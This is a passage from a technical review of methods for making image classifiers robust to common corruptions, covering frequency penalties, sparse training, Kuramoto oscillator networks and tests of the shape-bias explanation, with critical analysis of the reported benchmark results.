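The pattern of gains across corruptions looks like the effect of smoothing. Lukasik and colleagues report the clearest improvements on pixelation and on defocus, glass and Gaussian blur, and some improvement on JPEG compression. At the highest severity, accuracy fell slightly on brightness, contrast, colour saturation and impulse noise. They group impulse noise with the low-frequency corruptions, but Chan and colleagues score it among the highest in frequency. A more plausible explanation for the drop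 on impulse noise is that averaging usually handles isolated extreme pixels poorly.

The low-pass control gained about as much as the penalty on average but lost far more on clean images and contrast. The penalty lets the network keep a fine filter where the benefit outweighs the penalty, whereas a fixed low-pass filter removes fine detail whether or not it is useful. The penalty method was less dependable on full-sized photographs. Error on ImageNet-C fell from 54.5% to 52.0% or less for EfficientNet-B0 but rose from 41.9% to 44.3% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network with larger filters.

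### Removing connections during training

Dynamic sparse training keeps a share of a network's weights at zero, usually a fixed one, and uses no filter or penalty aimed at frequencies. At regular intervals, the algorithm removes the smallest active weights and activates the same number elsewhere, either at random or where the training signal is strongest. Some variants let the number of active weights shrink over time. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, propose that this method makes networks more robust to corruption than ordinary "dense" training, provided that the share of zeros is fairly low.

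Sparsity had a tiny effect on CIFAR-10-C. A dense VGG16 scored 73.32%, while three sparse methods with 40% of the weights at zero scored 73.64%, 73.47% and 73.32%. Wu and colleagues state that every sparse method beat dense training in all nine of their scenarios, but the third method only tied it here. They also single out 40% as a level at which the sparse methods did well on CIFAR-10-C, and picking a good level after seeing the results could alone produce a gain of a few tenths of a point. The advantage reached 0.9 points on CIFAR-100-C and 1.1 on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet.

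The gains tend to be larger on noise than on other corruptions. On ImageNet-C, one sparse ResNet-50 had nearly 25% higher relative accuracy on the most severe Gaussian and impulse noise (for example, going from 8% to 10% accuracy would be a 25% relative gain). Its average accuracy over all corruptions rose only from 38.4% to 38.6%.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues removed progressively more high or low frequencies from clean test images. Sparse networks did better than dense ones when high frequencies were removed, and about as well when low frequencies were removed. They conclude that sparsity acts as an implicit regulariser, meaning that it discourages overfitting as a side effect of training, and makes the network rely less on fine detail.

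This result is consistent with the gains on noise, but it is weak evidence about their cause. Removing an image's high frequencies blurs it, so the test partly measures robustness to blur, which is itself part of the robustness it is meant to explain. The test used CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, where the gains are larger than on CIFAR-10. A comparison with a dense network trained with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, would show whether removing connections matters or whether any extra regularisation would have the same effect.

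### The designs side by side

The designs differ in which corruptions they help and hurt. Like the low-pass control, the filter penalty improves results on blur, with small losses on brightness and contrast. LP-ReLU and sparse training help mainly on noise. The push-pull network that Ranabhat and colleagues tested also helps mainly on noise, but it does worse on fog and contrast, and LP-ReLU avoids those losses. The front end that Piper and colleagues modelled on early vision improved results on fog, but this was on Tiny ImageNet.

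Few of the experiments include a plain smoothing control. The last column gives the nearest comparison in each paper's main results. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Training | Gains | Losses | Smoothing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur before downsampling (Zhang) | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet-C: noise and pixelation, 4 to 5; fog and contrast, about 3 | Almost none; on CIFAR-10-C, average −1.2 in Lukasik and colleagues' test | Several blur widths, none at the input |
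| Anti-aliasing at chosen points (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet-C: mCE lower by 1.4, mostly frost, glass and zoom blur | Motion blur, pixelation | Blur at every convolution, clean images only |
| ASAP (Grabinski and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, clean | Average +0.2 to +3.2 | Clean −0.2 on one network; no scores by corruption | FLC pooling |
| LP-ReLU alone (Hossain and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, without the frequency augmentation | Noise, 18 to 24; frost, 12 | Defocus blur −7.8, zoom blur −2.1 | None |
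| Filter penalty (Lukasik and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, flips and crops | Average +4.1 to +6.2, mainly blur and pixelation | Clean −0.8 to −1.4; brightness, contrast and impulse noise slightly | Blur, wavelet and FLC pooling |
| Dynamic sparse training (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, same for sparse and dense | Average 0 to +0.3, mainly noise | None on average | None |
| Push-pull filters (tested by Ranabhat and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, flips and crops | Noise, 14 | Fog −5.9, contrast −4.1, clean −2.2 | None |
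| Early-vision front end (Piper and colleagues) | Tiny ImageNet, scaling, rotation, shifts and flips | Average +4.0; fog +4.6 | Clean accuracy | Oriented filters without the normalising block |

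## Oscillator networks, and what happens when the key component is removed

The designs so far add a filter, a penalty or a new activation function to an otherwise ordinary network. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) replace the network's basic unit with an oscillator. They present the resulting network, AKOrN, as resistant to adversarial attacks and common corruptions. They also trained a similar network without oscillators and tested AKOrN with one key operation removed. These comparisons give more direct evidence about structure than we have for most of the earlier designs.

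### How the oscillators work

Each unit in AKOrN is a vector of length 1 instead of the single number used in an ordinary network, so only its direction carries information. In the main CIFAR-10 networks, the vectors have two dimensions ($N=2$), so each one rotates like the hand of a clock. The design adapts the Kuramoto model, which describes how connected oscillators synchronize.

Each update of an oscillator $x_i$ has four steps:

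1. The network adds up the pull of the other oscillators, using learned weights $J_{ij}$ that can attract or repel. It also adds a constant pull $c_i$, which comes from the image or from the previous block of layers.
2. A projection removes the part of this pull that lies along the arrow itself. The rest is at right angles to the arrow and can only turn it.
3. A learned rotation $\Omega_i$ adds a turn that doesn't depend on the other oscillators.
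4. The arrow moves by a step of size $\gamma$, and the network rescales it to length 1. This puts it back on the circle, or on a sphere if $N$ is larger than 2.

In symbols,

$$
\Delta x_i=\Omega_i x_i+\operatorname{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad
\operatorname{Proj}_{x}(y)=y-\langle y,x\rangle x,\qquad
x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\gamma\Delta x_i}{\lVert x_i+\gamma\Delta x_i\rVert}
$$

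where $\langle y,x\rangle$ is the dot product. The convolutional version of AKOrN has three blocks with three updates each, and its oscillators interact within windows 9, 7 and 5 positions wide. At the end of each block, the network computes weighted sums of the arrows and keeps only the lengths of these sums. A length is large when the arrows in the sum agree and small when they cancel out. The mixed version uses attention in its last block, so that the strength of each connection depends on the current state of the oscillators.

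Synchronisation can amount to smoothing. With $N=2$, an angle $\theta_i$ describes each arrow, and a neighbour pulls with strength $J\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$. For small differences the sine is nearly equal to the difference itself. If the four nearest neighbours all attract equally, and nothing else acts on the oscillator, the update becomes

$$
\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\gamma J\,(\theta_{\text{left}}+\theta_{\text{right}}+\theta_{\text{up}}+\theta_{\text{down}}-4\theta_i)
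$$

This is ODF-Net's diffusion step with $\lambda=\gamma J$. But AKOrN learns its weights, and some may push oscillators apart, so AKOrN does not necessarily smooth.

### What "clean examples" means

Miyato and colleagues write that AKOrN is "robust by design, even when trained on only clean examples". They contrast it with networks that need adversarial training or that try to remove an attack from the image before classifying it. "Clean" therefore means free of adversarial examples, and the description is accurate in that sense, but it doesn't mean that AKOrN was trained on unaltered images.

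According to the appendix, Miyato and colleagues first trained AKOrN and a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet for 50 epochs with SimCLR, which teaches a network to produce similar features for two randomly altered copies of the same image. They then trained both networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with random scaling, crops, flips, colour jitter and AugMix.

Using AugMix makes this training corruption-aware. Colour jitter may resemble the test corruptions even more closely, since it usually changes brightness and contrast at random.

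The baselines in the comparison did not all have the same documented training:

| Network | Pretraining on Tiny ImageNet | AugMix and colour jitter |
|---|---|---|
| AKOrN, both versions | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | Yes |
| ItrConv (matched network without oscillators) | Probably, as it shares AKOrN's settings | Probably, for the same reason |
| Vision transformer | Not described | Not described |
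| Networks from a public robustness leaderboard | Their designers' own training | Their designers' own training |

The comparison with ResNet-18 is fair, but it measures what oscillators add to AugMix and the other augmentations. It can't show whether AKOrN would resist corruptions without those augmentations.

Training probably matters much more than the oscillators here. The ResNet-18 compared with AKOrN scores 81.5% on corrupted images at severity 5 alone, according to the appendix. Modas's ordinary ResNet-18 scored 74.0% averaged over all five severities and would presumably do worse at severity 5, so the gap between the two ResNets is at least 7.5 points. That is five times the 1.5 points separating the first ResNet-18 from the convolutional AKOrN.

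### Comparing AKOrN with a matched network

ItrConv is the best control for the oscillators. Like AKOrN, it repeats its convolutions with shared weights, and it has the same window sizes and number of channels, but its units are ordinary numbers rather than oscillators. Adversarial accuracy in the table is the share of images a network still classifies correctly after small, deliberately chosen changes.

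| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy, severity 5 | Drop | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 81.5 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer | 91.4 | 81.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| ItrConv | 93.5 | 83.6 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| AKOrN, convolutional, $N=2$ | 88.9 | 83.0 | 5.9 | 58.9 |
| AKOrN, mixed, $N=2$ | 91.2 | 86.4 | 4.8 | 51.6 |
| AKOrN, mixed, $N=4$ | 93.5 | 84.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

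On corrupted images, the convolutional AKOrN scores 1.5 points higher than the ResNet-18 but 0.6 points lower than ItrConv, which repeats convolutions with large windows and has no oscillators. AKOrN's advantage over the ResNet-18 therefore does not require oscillators.

The mixed AKOrN is the stronger case, scoring 2.8 points above ItrConv. However, it also uses attention and a different number of updates, and Miyato and colleagues give no CIFAR-10-C result for a mixed network without oscillators. The closest comparison is between its two- and four-dimensional versions. The two-dimensional version is 2.3 points less accurate on clean images but 2.4 points more accurate on corrupted ones, which is some evidence that the tighter constraint on the oscillators helps with corruptions. None of these results include a measure of variation between seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to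 chance.

Oscillators seem to improve calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On corrupted images, the average mismatch is 1.3 points for the convolutional AKOrN, 5.9 for ItrConv and 8.9 for the ResNet-18.

Synchronisation may also matter more on other tasks. *Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Through Complex-Valued Representations and Kuramoto Synchronization Dynamics* (Muzellec et al., 2025) found that networks with Kuramoto synchronisation did better than similar ones without it on images with several objects, such as overlapping handwritten digits, and on noisy inputs.

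### Removing the projection

Miyato and colleagues also trained a version of AKOrN without the projection in step 2. They kept the rescaling in step 4, so the units were still arrows of length 1 that pulled on each other. For comparison, they trained ResNets on images with enough added Gaussian noise to lower clean accuracy to about AKOrN's level.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Drop | Adversarial accuracy |
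|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN with projection | 84.6 | 78.3 | 6.3 | 64.9 |
| AKOrN without projection | 89.9 | 82.4 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| ResNet, noise of 0.2 | 85.2 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 22.3 |
| ResNet, noise of 0.225 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |

(The full AKOrN is less accurate here than in the main results, so its training evidently differed, perhaps by leaving out the pretraining. Scores from the two tables therefore aren't comparable.)

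Removing the projection eliminates almost all of AKOrN's adversarial robustness but raises its corruption accuracy by 4.1 points. An explanation of why AKOrN resists attacks therefore does not explain its score on CIFAR-10-C.

The equations suggest why such a small change has such a large effect, although Miyato and colleagues do not make or test this argument. Suppose the total pull has strength $r$ and points at an angle $\varphi$ from an arrow in two dimensions. Ignoring the arrow's own rotation, one update turns it by

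$$
\arctan(\gamma r\sin\varphi)\ \text{ with the projection,}\qquad
\arctan\frac{\gamma r\sin\varphi}{1+\gamma r\cos\varphi}\ \text{ without it}
$$

For $\gamma r=5$ and $\varphi=30°$, the arrow turns 68° with the projection and 25° without it. The 68° turn takes it far past the direction of the pull, and it may swing back at the next update. The arrow can't overshoot without the projection, because its new direction always lies between its old one and that of the pull.

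If the trained network has strong pulls, overshooting could explain why Miyato and colleagues saw the oscillator states fluctuate with $N=2$. These fluctuations would act like noise inside the network. They could make training harder, which would fit the lower clean accuracy, and could also make a good attack harder to compute. Some of the 64.9% might then reflect the difficulty of attacking the network more than real insensitivity to small changes. Miyato and colleagues used an attack that allows for randomness in the network, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

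Comparing AKOrN with the two noise-trained ResNets tests whether it merely behaves like a network trained to tolerate noise. AKOrN beats them by 3.2 and 4.7 points on corrupted images, at about the same clean accuracy. However, these ResNets are weak baselines, because their training noise lowered clean accuracy by about nine points, and someone aiming to do well on CIFAR-10-C would choose weaker noise. Yin and colleagues trained a larger network with Gaussian noise and kept 93.7% clean accuracy, with 82.9% on their own list of corruptions.

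The projection ablation also doesn't test oscillators as a whole. Miyato and colleagues removed both the projection and the rescaling only for Sudoku and for finding objects in images. Performance fell considerably on both tasks, but neither measures accuracy on corrupted images.

### Better pretraining for the same network

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the convolutional AKOrN but changes its training. Its method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), first trains the network without labels to predict the features of one randomly altered copy of a CIFAR-10 image from those of another copy. It then trains the network on the labelled images in the usual way.

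OPL improves on AKOrN for all 15 corruptions. The table shows scores averaged over all five severities, with the largest gains first. The last column gives the scores of Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network for comparison.

| Corruption | AKOrN (%) | OPL (%) | Change | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 80.7 | 84.2 | +3.5 | – |
| Zoom blur | 83.6 | 86.1 | +2.5 | 82.8 |
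| Snow | 78.4 | 80.8 | +2.5 | 82.6 |
| Contrast | 78.4 | 80.8 | +2.4 | 77.0 |
| Brightness | 83.8 | 86.2 | +2.4 | 87.0 |
| Pixelation | 83.6 | 85.9 | +2.3 | 85.3 |
| Elastic | 79.9 | 82.0 | +2.1 | 81.7 |
| Fog | 75.6 | 77.6 | +2.0 | 72.7 |
| Defocus blur | 82.9 | 84.8 | +1.9 | 83.6 |
| Glass blur | 77.5 | 79.3 | +1.8 | 80.2 |
| Motion blur | 79.7 | 81.4 | +1.7 | 80.5 |
| JPEG | 83.1 | 84.7 | +1.6 | 85.4 |
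| Shot noise | 82.9 | 83.9 | +0.9 | 82.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.1 | 82.9 | +0.7 | – |
| Impulse noise | 78.2 | 78.6 | +0.4 | 68.8 |
| Average | 80.7 | 82.6 | +1.9 | 81.0 |
| Clean images | 85.0 | 86.8 | +1.8 | 87.3 |

With OPL, accuracy rises by 1.8 points on clean images and 1.9 points on corrupted images, so the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy shrinks only from 4.3 points to 4.2. Habibi and colleagues take the results as evidence that OPL's robustness extends to common corruptions, but OPL is slightly more accurate on almost every kind of image, corrupted or not. The consistent gains across 15 corruptions add little evidence of robustness, because all 15 tests use the same photographs and a better classifier should improve on most of the tests.

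Smoothing doesn't explain the gain from OPL, which averages only 0.7 points on the three noise corruptions and 2.2 on the others. Combining similar corruptions into nine groups raises the average gain slightly, to 2.1 points. OPL therefore passes the regrouping test that the low-pass filter failed, but so would a network that improved equally on all images, clean or corrupted. The test can show that a gain is broad, but a comparison with clean accuracy is needed to show that it is specific to corruption.

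AKOrN's strengths and weaknesses look more like those of an adversarially trained network than those of a network with a low-pass filter. Across the 13 corruptions on both lists, its scores correlate at about 0.8 with those for adversarial training, 0.4 with those for the low-pass filter and 0.2 with those for ordinary training. Both AKOrN and the adversarially trained network lose little on most noise and do badly on fog. The comparison is rough because the networks and augmentations differ.

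The gain from OPL isn't structural either, since both networks have the same architecture. OPL also used over three times as much computation in training as AKOrN, and a longer ordinary training run might have closed some of the gap. These scores also can't be treated as results of clean training, because the augmentation for the labelled images may well include AugMix, as AKOrN's original training did. Habibi and colleagues identify that augmentation only by the name of a function in their code, "augmentation_strong".

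It is also unclear whether OPL's clean and corrupted scores come from the same trained network. Habibi and colleagues don't specify which version they tested on CIFAR-10-C. One table lists a clean accuracy of 86.81% for a network pretrained for 400 epochs, while another lists the same accuracy for one pretrained for 700. In the second table, a 400-epoch run with otherwise the same settings reaches 87.20%. If that run produced the corruption scores, the drop would be 4.6 points, larger than AKOrN's. The results therefore don't show that the drop shrank, although the 1.9-point gain in corruption accuracy doesn't depend on which network was tested.

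OPL's main result is its adversarial accuracy, which averages 76.6% over five runs, compared with 65.0% for AKOrN. But attack images made for a different network reduced OPL's accuracy further, to 70.6%. An attack tailored to a network should normally reduce its accuracy more than one made for another network, so 76.6% is probably too high. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower it.

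### Accuracy or drop?

The size of AKOrN's robustness advantage depends heavily on the score used. The convolutional AKOrN is only 1.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-18 on corrupted images, but it loses less than half as much accuracy under corruption (5.9 points versus 12.9).

Part of the reason may be AKOrN's lower clean accuracy, which also flattered the drop of Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network. To estimate the size of this effect, let $a$ be a network's clean accuracy, $s$ the share of its correct answers that stay correct under corruption, and $g$ the share of its wrong answers that become correct by luck. Then

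$$
\text{corruption accuracy}=a\,s+(1-a)\,g,\qquad
\text{drop}=a\,(1-s)-(1-a)\,g
$$

Suppose two networks both have $s=0.9$ and $g=0.2$, so that corruption affects their answers in the same way. If the first has 95% clean accuracy, it falls to 86.5%, a drop of 8.5 points. If the second has 85% clean accuracy, it falls to 79.5%, a drop of 5.5 points. The second network drops less because it has fewer correct answers to lose and more wrong ones that might be corrected.

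This is enough to explain how AKOrN's projection affects the drop. With $g=0.2$, $s$ comes out at about 0.89 both with and without the projection, and varying $g$ from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the comparison by only about a point. The projection makes the drop 1.2 points smaller because it lowers clean accuracy, and there is no sign that it protects correct answers from corruption.

The comparison with ItrConv is less clear. The same calculation gives an $s$ of 0.91 for the convolutional AKOrN and 0.88 for ItrConv, so AKOrN does keep more of its correct answers. But the images that AKOrN misclassifies even when they are clean are probably difficult ones, which ItrConv would often misclassify once they were corrupted. If such images accounted for AKOrN's entire 4.6-point deficit on clean images, its corruption accuracy would equal ItrConv's 83.6%, and its drop would be 5.3 points. The actual figures,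 83.0% and 5.9 points, are close. AKOrN's small drop may therefore mean only that it already misclassifies clean images that ItrConv misclassifies once they are corrupted.

Low clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a small drop, though. The noise-trained ResNets start at 84% or 85% and still lose ten points.

Corruption accuracy is useful for choosing a network because it counts correct answers. If a share $p$ of the images has corruption of severity 5 and the rest are clean, the ResNet-18's expected accuracy is $94.4-12.9p$ and the convolutional AKOrN's is $88.9-5.9p$. Despite its much smaller drop in accuracy, the AKOrN is more accurate in expectation only if $p$ is above 79%. For the mixed AKOrN, the threshold is 39%. A small drop also doesn't guarantee a useful network, since one that gives the same answer for every image has a drop of zero.

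The argument for measuring the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy is that it separates resistance to corruption from general improvement. OPL gained 1.9 points on corrupted images, but its clean accuracy rose by nearly as much, which suggests that most of the gain was general improvement. The drop also indicates how much a network's results on good photographs will overstate its performance on bad ones.

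A fairer comparison would use only the pictures that both networks classify correctly when clean, and report how many of these each network still gets right under each corruption. Both networks would then start at 100%. This needs only their predictions for individual images, with no further training. Because it would leave out pictures that only one network can classify, it should be reported alongside corruption accuracy. For AKOrN and ItrConv, it would show whether the oscillators help the network recognise corrupted pictures or only make it fail on the difficult ones before they are corrupted.

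## Tests of the claim that shape explains the gain

Counting correct answers can show that a network is robust, but not why. The usual explanation for structural gains on CIFAR-10-C is shape. Ranabhat and colleagues and Patel and colleagues both rely on it, and it has three premises:

1. Ordinary convolutional networks classify mostly by texture, such as fur or feathers, while people classify by shape.
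2. Corruptions destroy texture but leave shape largely intact.
3. A network that relies more on shape will therefore be more robust.

Most direct tests use ImageNet photographs, which can show far more texture than 32×32-pixel images. These tests give some support to the first two premises but are evidence against the third.

### Pictures whose shape and texture disagree

The argument comes largely from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Each network had to choose one of 16 categories. Its shape bias is

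$$
\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}
$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the picture's shape and texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People scored 96% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 22%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. To check that the repainting had removed useful texture, they tested a network that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of stylised ones.

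The table shows how the ResNet-50s did on ImageNet-C. Apart from clean accuracy, the figures are errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Noise | Blur | Contrast | Fog | JPEG | All 15 (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 71.4 | 66.1 | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| Stylised only | 60.2 | 72.2 | 86.1 | 63.6 | 66.0 | 89.3 | 77.3 |
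| Both | 74.6 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.3 |

Training on both stylised and ordinary images clearly helped, and stylised images are a competitive augmentation. But the network trained on stylised images alone, which had a shape bias of 81%, had a slightly higher mCE than the network trained on ordinary images. Its accuracy on clean images was also 16 points lower, so corruption reduced its accuracy by much less.

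The stylised-only network did better on noise and contrast but worse on blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. A low-pass filter has nearly the opposite effect on CIFAR-10-C, raising accuracy most on blur and lowering it on contrast. So a network can be strongly shape-biased without smoothing its input, and a gain on blur is not a sign of shape bias. ODF-Net gains on both blur and contrast, so it matches neither pattern.

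### Whether texture is what networks use

Cue-conflict images show which cue a network favors when shape and texture disagree, but not which cue it depends on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, and copies pieces of outline along with it. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces.

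| Change to the image | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid | 76% | 28% | 62% |

(Each figure is accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.)

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. The 80% overstates the evidence against texture, because their filter leaves about half of the picture's high-frequency energy. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, since an eye-sized pattern could count as small shape or large texture. Still, the first premise is much less secure than it would seem from the cue-conflict scores alone. The gap between 28% and 62% also comes from training, since both networks have the same architecture.

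The same measurements bear on the second premise. A mild Gaussian blur removed about two-thirds of the high-frequency energy and, by the measure that Burgert and colleagues use for shape, about a third of the edge structure. Blur therefore damages both texture and shape, though it damages texture more. On a 32-pixel image, the distinction must be even weaker.

### More shape bias without more robustness

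Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested the third premise directly in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes and varied the training images. Some networks trained on edge maps, which show white outlines on black and contain no texture. Others trained on stylised photographs, stylised edge maps or blends. Each of these networks trained on its modified images first, then on ordinary photographs as well. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results.

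| Special training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Shape answers are counted out of 100 cue-conflict images. Training on edge maps quadrupled shape answers but lowered corruption accuracy by 2.7 points. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other specially trained network. Across all six networks, the correlation between shape answers and corruption accuracy is almost zero. Training with style transfer predicts robustness much better, since the four networks trained with it had corruption accuracy about 7 points or more above the other two.

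Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make a network robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They found that shape bias and robustness were also separable in three other architectures and in a test on 200 classes. In ResNet-50, edge maps lowered corruption accuracy from 58.0% to 52.2%.

After training on edge maps, the network's first-layer filters looked like oriented edge detectors, much like those that Patel and colleagues build into ODF-Net. Such filters evidently aren't enough to make a network robust, which raises a difficulty for ODF-Net.

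Across their 48 ResNet-50 models, Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and robustness in those trained without adversarial training. In the adversarially trained models, robustness rose with shape bias and then fell. Models with more shape bias were also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Their results also show that shape bias and a preference for coarse detail are different properties. The two correlate at 0.66, but there are clear exceptions. The network trained on stylised images has a shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency score of 0.56, while the ordinary network scores 0.21 and 0.63. By these measures, the ordinary network is less shape-biased but copes relatively better with smoothed pictures.

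The study's correlations across models can't rule out that shape bias helps when everything else stays fixed. And because every model has the same architecture, the results don't cover shape bias that comes from the architecture.

### Looking for a frequency measure that predicts robustness

If shape bias doesn't predict robustness, some property of how a network responds to image frequencies might. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for such a property in *Models Out Of Line*, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their new measures rely on the fact that the phases of the waves that make up an image carry most of its outlines, because an edge appears where the crests of many waves line up.

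They kept the phases of a test image but replaced the amplitudes of its low-frequency Fourier components with those of another image, in 100 steps. The result looks odd, but a person can still recognise it. They recorded how soon each network's prediction changed and how erratically it varied along the way. They also changed the phases and kept the amplitudes, which destroys the content. A network that depends on outlines should tolerate changes in amplitude but not in phase.

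The CIFAR-10 networks covered three architectures, six ways of pruning (deleting weights) and five pruning levels from 50% to 95%. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained them with no augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise. They also tried older measures, including clean accuracy and how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in its input.

No measure predicted robustness in every case. Among the pruned networks, clean accuracy often predicted robustness to low-frequency corruptions well, but not to pixelation, Gaussian noise or impulse noise. For one family of pruning methods, networks with higher clean accuracy could even do worse on high-frequency corruptions. The new measures sometimes helped, but they didn't explain most of the differences on high-frequency corruptions, where structural gains tend to be largest.

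The new measures predicted robustness much better on 33 ImageNet networks derived from CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. Among these networks, tolerance of changed wave strengths often explained at least 90% of the variation in accuracy on altered images. A frequency measure can therefore predict robustness well within one family of networks and poorly in another, so a low-frequency or phase score for a new architecture is weak evidence of robustness until someone has checked the measure on similar networks.

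### Two losses meant to encourage shape

Ranabhat and colleagues tried to produce shape bias on CIFAR-10 and tested two additions to the usual classification loss of a ResNet-18. Patel and colleagues cite this work as an example of shape-consistent learning that improves robustness.

The frequency loss compares a layer's response to its input with its response to a smoothed copy:

$$
\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+0.2\sum_{l=1}^{3}\operatorname{MSE}\big(W_l*x_l,\;W_l*Gx_l\big)
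$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to layer $l$, $W_l$ denotes the layer's filters, $G$ is a Gaussian low-pass filter, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The idea is that texture lies in high frequencies and shape in low ones, so features that remain after smoothing should be shape features.

The equation itself shows why this doesn't follow, although Ranabhat and colleagues don't discuss the point. Convolution is linear, so the difference between the two responses is just the response to what the smoothing removed, $W*(x-Gx)$. For the first layer, with one colour channel and ignoring the image borders, the penalty is then proportional to

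$$
\sum_{u,v}\big|\hat W[u,v]\big|^2\,\big(1-G[u,v]\big)^2\,\big|\hat x[u,v]\big|^2
$$

The penalty depends on the strength of each wave in the image but not on its phase. Shifting every wave by a random amount turns a photograph of a horse into a formless pattern but leaves the penalty exactly the same, so the penalty contains no information about shape. It penalises any response to fine detail, whether the detail comes from fur or from the sharp outline of a leg. In effect, it does the same thing as the filter penalty that Lukasik and colleagues used.

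Training can also lower the penalty in the loss by shrinking a layer's weights, which doesn't change the network's predictions because a standard ResNet rescales the output of each convolution. This may be one reason the effect is so small.

The second addition is a contrastive loss:

$$
q_{ij}=\frac{e^{f_i\cdot f_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{f_i\cdot f_k/\tau}},\qquad
\mathcal L_{\text{con}}=-\sum_i\;\underset{j\in P(i)}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\log q_{ij}
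$$

The vector $f_i$ has length 1 and summarises picture $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is picture $j$'s share of picture $i$'s total similarity to the rest of the current batch. $P(i)$ is the set of other pictures of the same class in that batch, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when pictures of the same class have similar vectors and pictures of different classes don't. Any feature that pictures of a class share can therefore lower the loss, including texture or a blue background behind aeroplanes. Ranabhat and colleagues reason that the shared features should be shapes, because cats vary more in colour than in form. They acknowledge the problem with backgrounds but did not test for it.

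The table gives the change in accuracy from each loss, in percentage points.

| Corruption | Frequency loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | +3.13 | +1.14 |
| Glass blur | +2.72 | +0.02 |
| Gaussian blur | +2.18 | +0.60 |
| Zoom blur | +2.08 | +1.65 |
| Defocus blur | +1.60 | +1.12 |
| Snow | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Motion blur | +1.08 | +0.86 |
| Pixelation | +0.86 | −0.13 |
| Elastic | +0.57 | +0.87 |
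| JPEG | +0.57 | +1.71 |
| Spatter | +0.18 | +1.87 |
| Shot noise | +0.12 | −0.51 |
| Speckle noise | +0.07 | +0.25 |
| Saturate | −0.06 | +2.70 |
| Brightness | −0.08 | +1.95 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.30 | −2.48 |
| Contrast | −1.24 | +0.77 |
| Fog | −1.94 | +0.59 |
| Impulse noise | −7.53 | +1.14 |
| Average of 19 | +0.27 | +0.80 |
| Clean images | −0.59 | +1.37 |

The frequency loss seems to act like weak smoothing. It helps with every blur and hurts on fog and contrast. Over the usual 15 corruptions, its changes in performance correlate at about 0.5 with those from Modas's low-pass training, or about 0.75 if impulse noise is excluded.

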